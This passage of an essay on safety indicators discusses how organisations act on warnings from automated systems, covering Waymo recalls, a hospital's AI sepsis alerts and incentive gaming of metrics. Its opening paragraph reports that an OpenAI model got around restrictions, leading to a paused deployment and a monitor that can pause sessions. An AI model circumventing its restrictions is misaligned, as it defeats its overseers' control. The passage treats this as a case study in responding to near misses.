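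OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model in 2026 after monitoring showed it getting around restrictions. The company turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that could pause a session. It restored limited access after replaying some of the earlier tasks, and in July reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. This is a good example of acting on near misses and setting conditions for a restart. But OpenAI mentions no numerical threshold in its account, so staff appear to have judged individual incidents serious enough to act on, as Hopkins recommends for warnings that are too unusual to track by counting.

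In August OpenAI slowed development partly because it had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability, a threshold it had set in advance in its safety rules. A capability test is a leading indicator because it can give a warning before a model attacks anyone. However, OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for its new safeguards, so it was not responding only to a leading indicator.

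The robotaxi company Waymo is a clearer case of a count prompting a change before anyone was hurt. From August 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, collected videos of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cars that had stopped or were stopping would set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

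By 24 November the district had cited 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. An NHTSA official asked the company whether it would do so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo had updated its software in mid-November and decided to recall the cars, but it declined to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It said that nobody had been injured and that its cars now performed "better than human drivers" in this respect (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*).

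The district wanted a restriction until Waymo had proved the repair, while Waymo thought the repair was enough. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported that Waymo cars were involved in further school bus incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. Two incidents don't show that the update failed, since that also depends on how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. But they support the district's view that the cars should have passed a test period before driving near schools at those hours.

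In May 2026 Waymo chose to restrict its service, pausing freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because of problems in construction zones while still driving on ordinary streets. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes the company as wanting to add "recent technical learnings" to its software, which doesn't show what measure had changed or by how much. In July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described the defect. The cars could enter construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

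An organisation that restricts an AI system should count how often the dangerous situation still occurs, and stop the system if the restriction isn't working. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had no complete fix after floodwater swept one of its empty cars into a creek in San Antonio in April, so it limited when and where its cars could drive. But on 20 May another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

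During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily disabled its AI sepsis alerts after the pattern of alerts changed, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The hospital acted on output drift, but the article doesn't establish whether the decision protected patients.

### When pay depends on an indicator

When pay depends on an indicator, people have a reason to improve the figure without reducing the danger. Hopkins points out in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that managers can inflate activity counts in good faith, whereas understating failures usually requires some dishonesty.

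This distinction is less reliable for AI. An alarm on a storage tank either sounds or doesn't, but deciding whether a dose is wrong takes judgement. A manager could sincerely argue that a dose should count as wrong only if it is off by 20% instead of 10%, which would immediately lower the error rate.

Tests can also become easier. Suppose a hospital plants errors to test its doctors, who catch 95% of the obvious ones and 65% of the subtle ones. If the test contains equal numbers of each, they catch 80% overall. If the hospital made four-fifths of the errors obvious, the figure would rise to 89% without any doctor checking more carefully. Whoever chooses the errors should therefore not receive a bonus that depends on the result.

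Counting failures also encourages staff to hide them, especially when the counts rely on staff reporting their own mistakes. The hospital should not pay bonuses for fewer near misses, which would give nurses a reason not to report them, or for more reports, which would fill the system with trivial ones.

Very good results need checking too. Ian Whewell (2012), a former offshore safety regulator, warns in *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries* that on traffic-light reports "greens are not always good". He wants companies to treat a near-perfect record with caution and reward people who report bad news honestly. A control chart can show when a result is improbably good. If doctors normally catch 80% of seeded errors, they would catch 49 or 50 out of 50 only about once in 5,000 tests. They may have improved enormously, but more likely the errors were too easy or somebody told them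 what to look for.

Despite these risks, there is a good case for holding executives accountable. BP counted the leaks at Texas City, but the rising total had no consequences for the people who controlled the budget. Hopkins argues that indicators are worth developing only if they drive improvement, and that senior managers have the most influence over safety. Accident investigators routinely identify overworked staff and cost cutting as contributing causes, and a shift supervisor has little control over either.

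The Baker panel recommended that a significant part of refinery managers' pay depend on process safety. Hopkins doubts that the money matters much to the most senior executives, since their shares are often worth far more than a safety bonus. He thinks the bonus works through pride and reputation. If so, a modest bonus could be enough, and a poor safety rating from the chief executive might work nearly as well.

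Executives also need goals that they can influence. Hopkins suggests making a personnel manager responsible for filling safety-critical jobs. He doesn't think every goal needs a number, and one chief executive he studied wrote individual objectives for senior managers and judged how far they had met them. At the invented hospital, the finance director could be responsible for funding the pharmacist's monthly review, and the head of IT for keeping the previous version of the tool ready to restore. The medical director could be responsible for how the hospital responds to alarms, with an outside reviewer checking some of the closed investigations to make sure they aren't rushed.

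Regulators can demand accountability without changing anyone's pay. After Texas City, HSE inspectors expected the heads of offshore oil companies to explain how they monitored major hazards, and expected boards to see figures on those hazards as well as injury rates. According to Whewell, inspectors also compared companies' backlogs of safety-critical maintenance and put pressure on the worst performers, although the companies measured their backlogs differently. A hospital board could start by asking its executives to describe the dosing tool's last alarm and how they responded.
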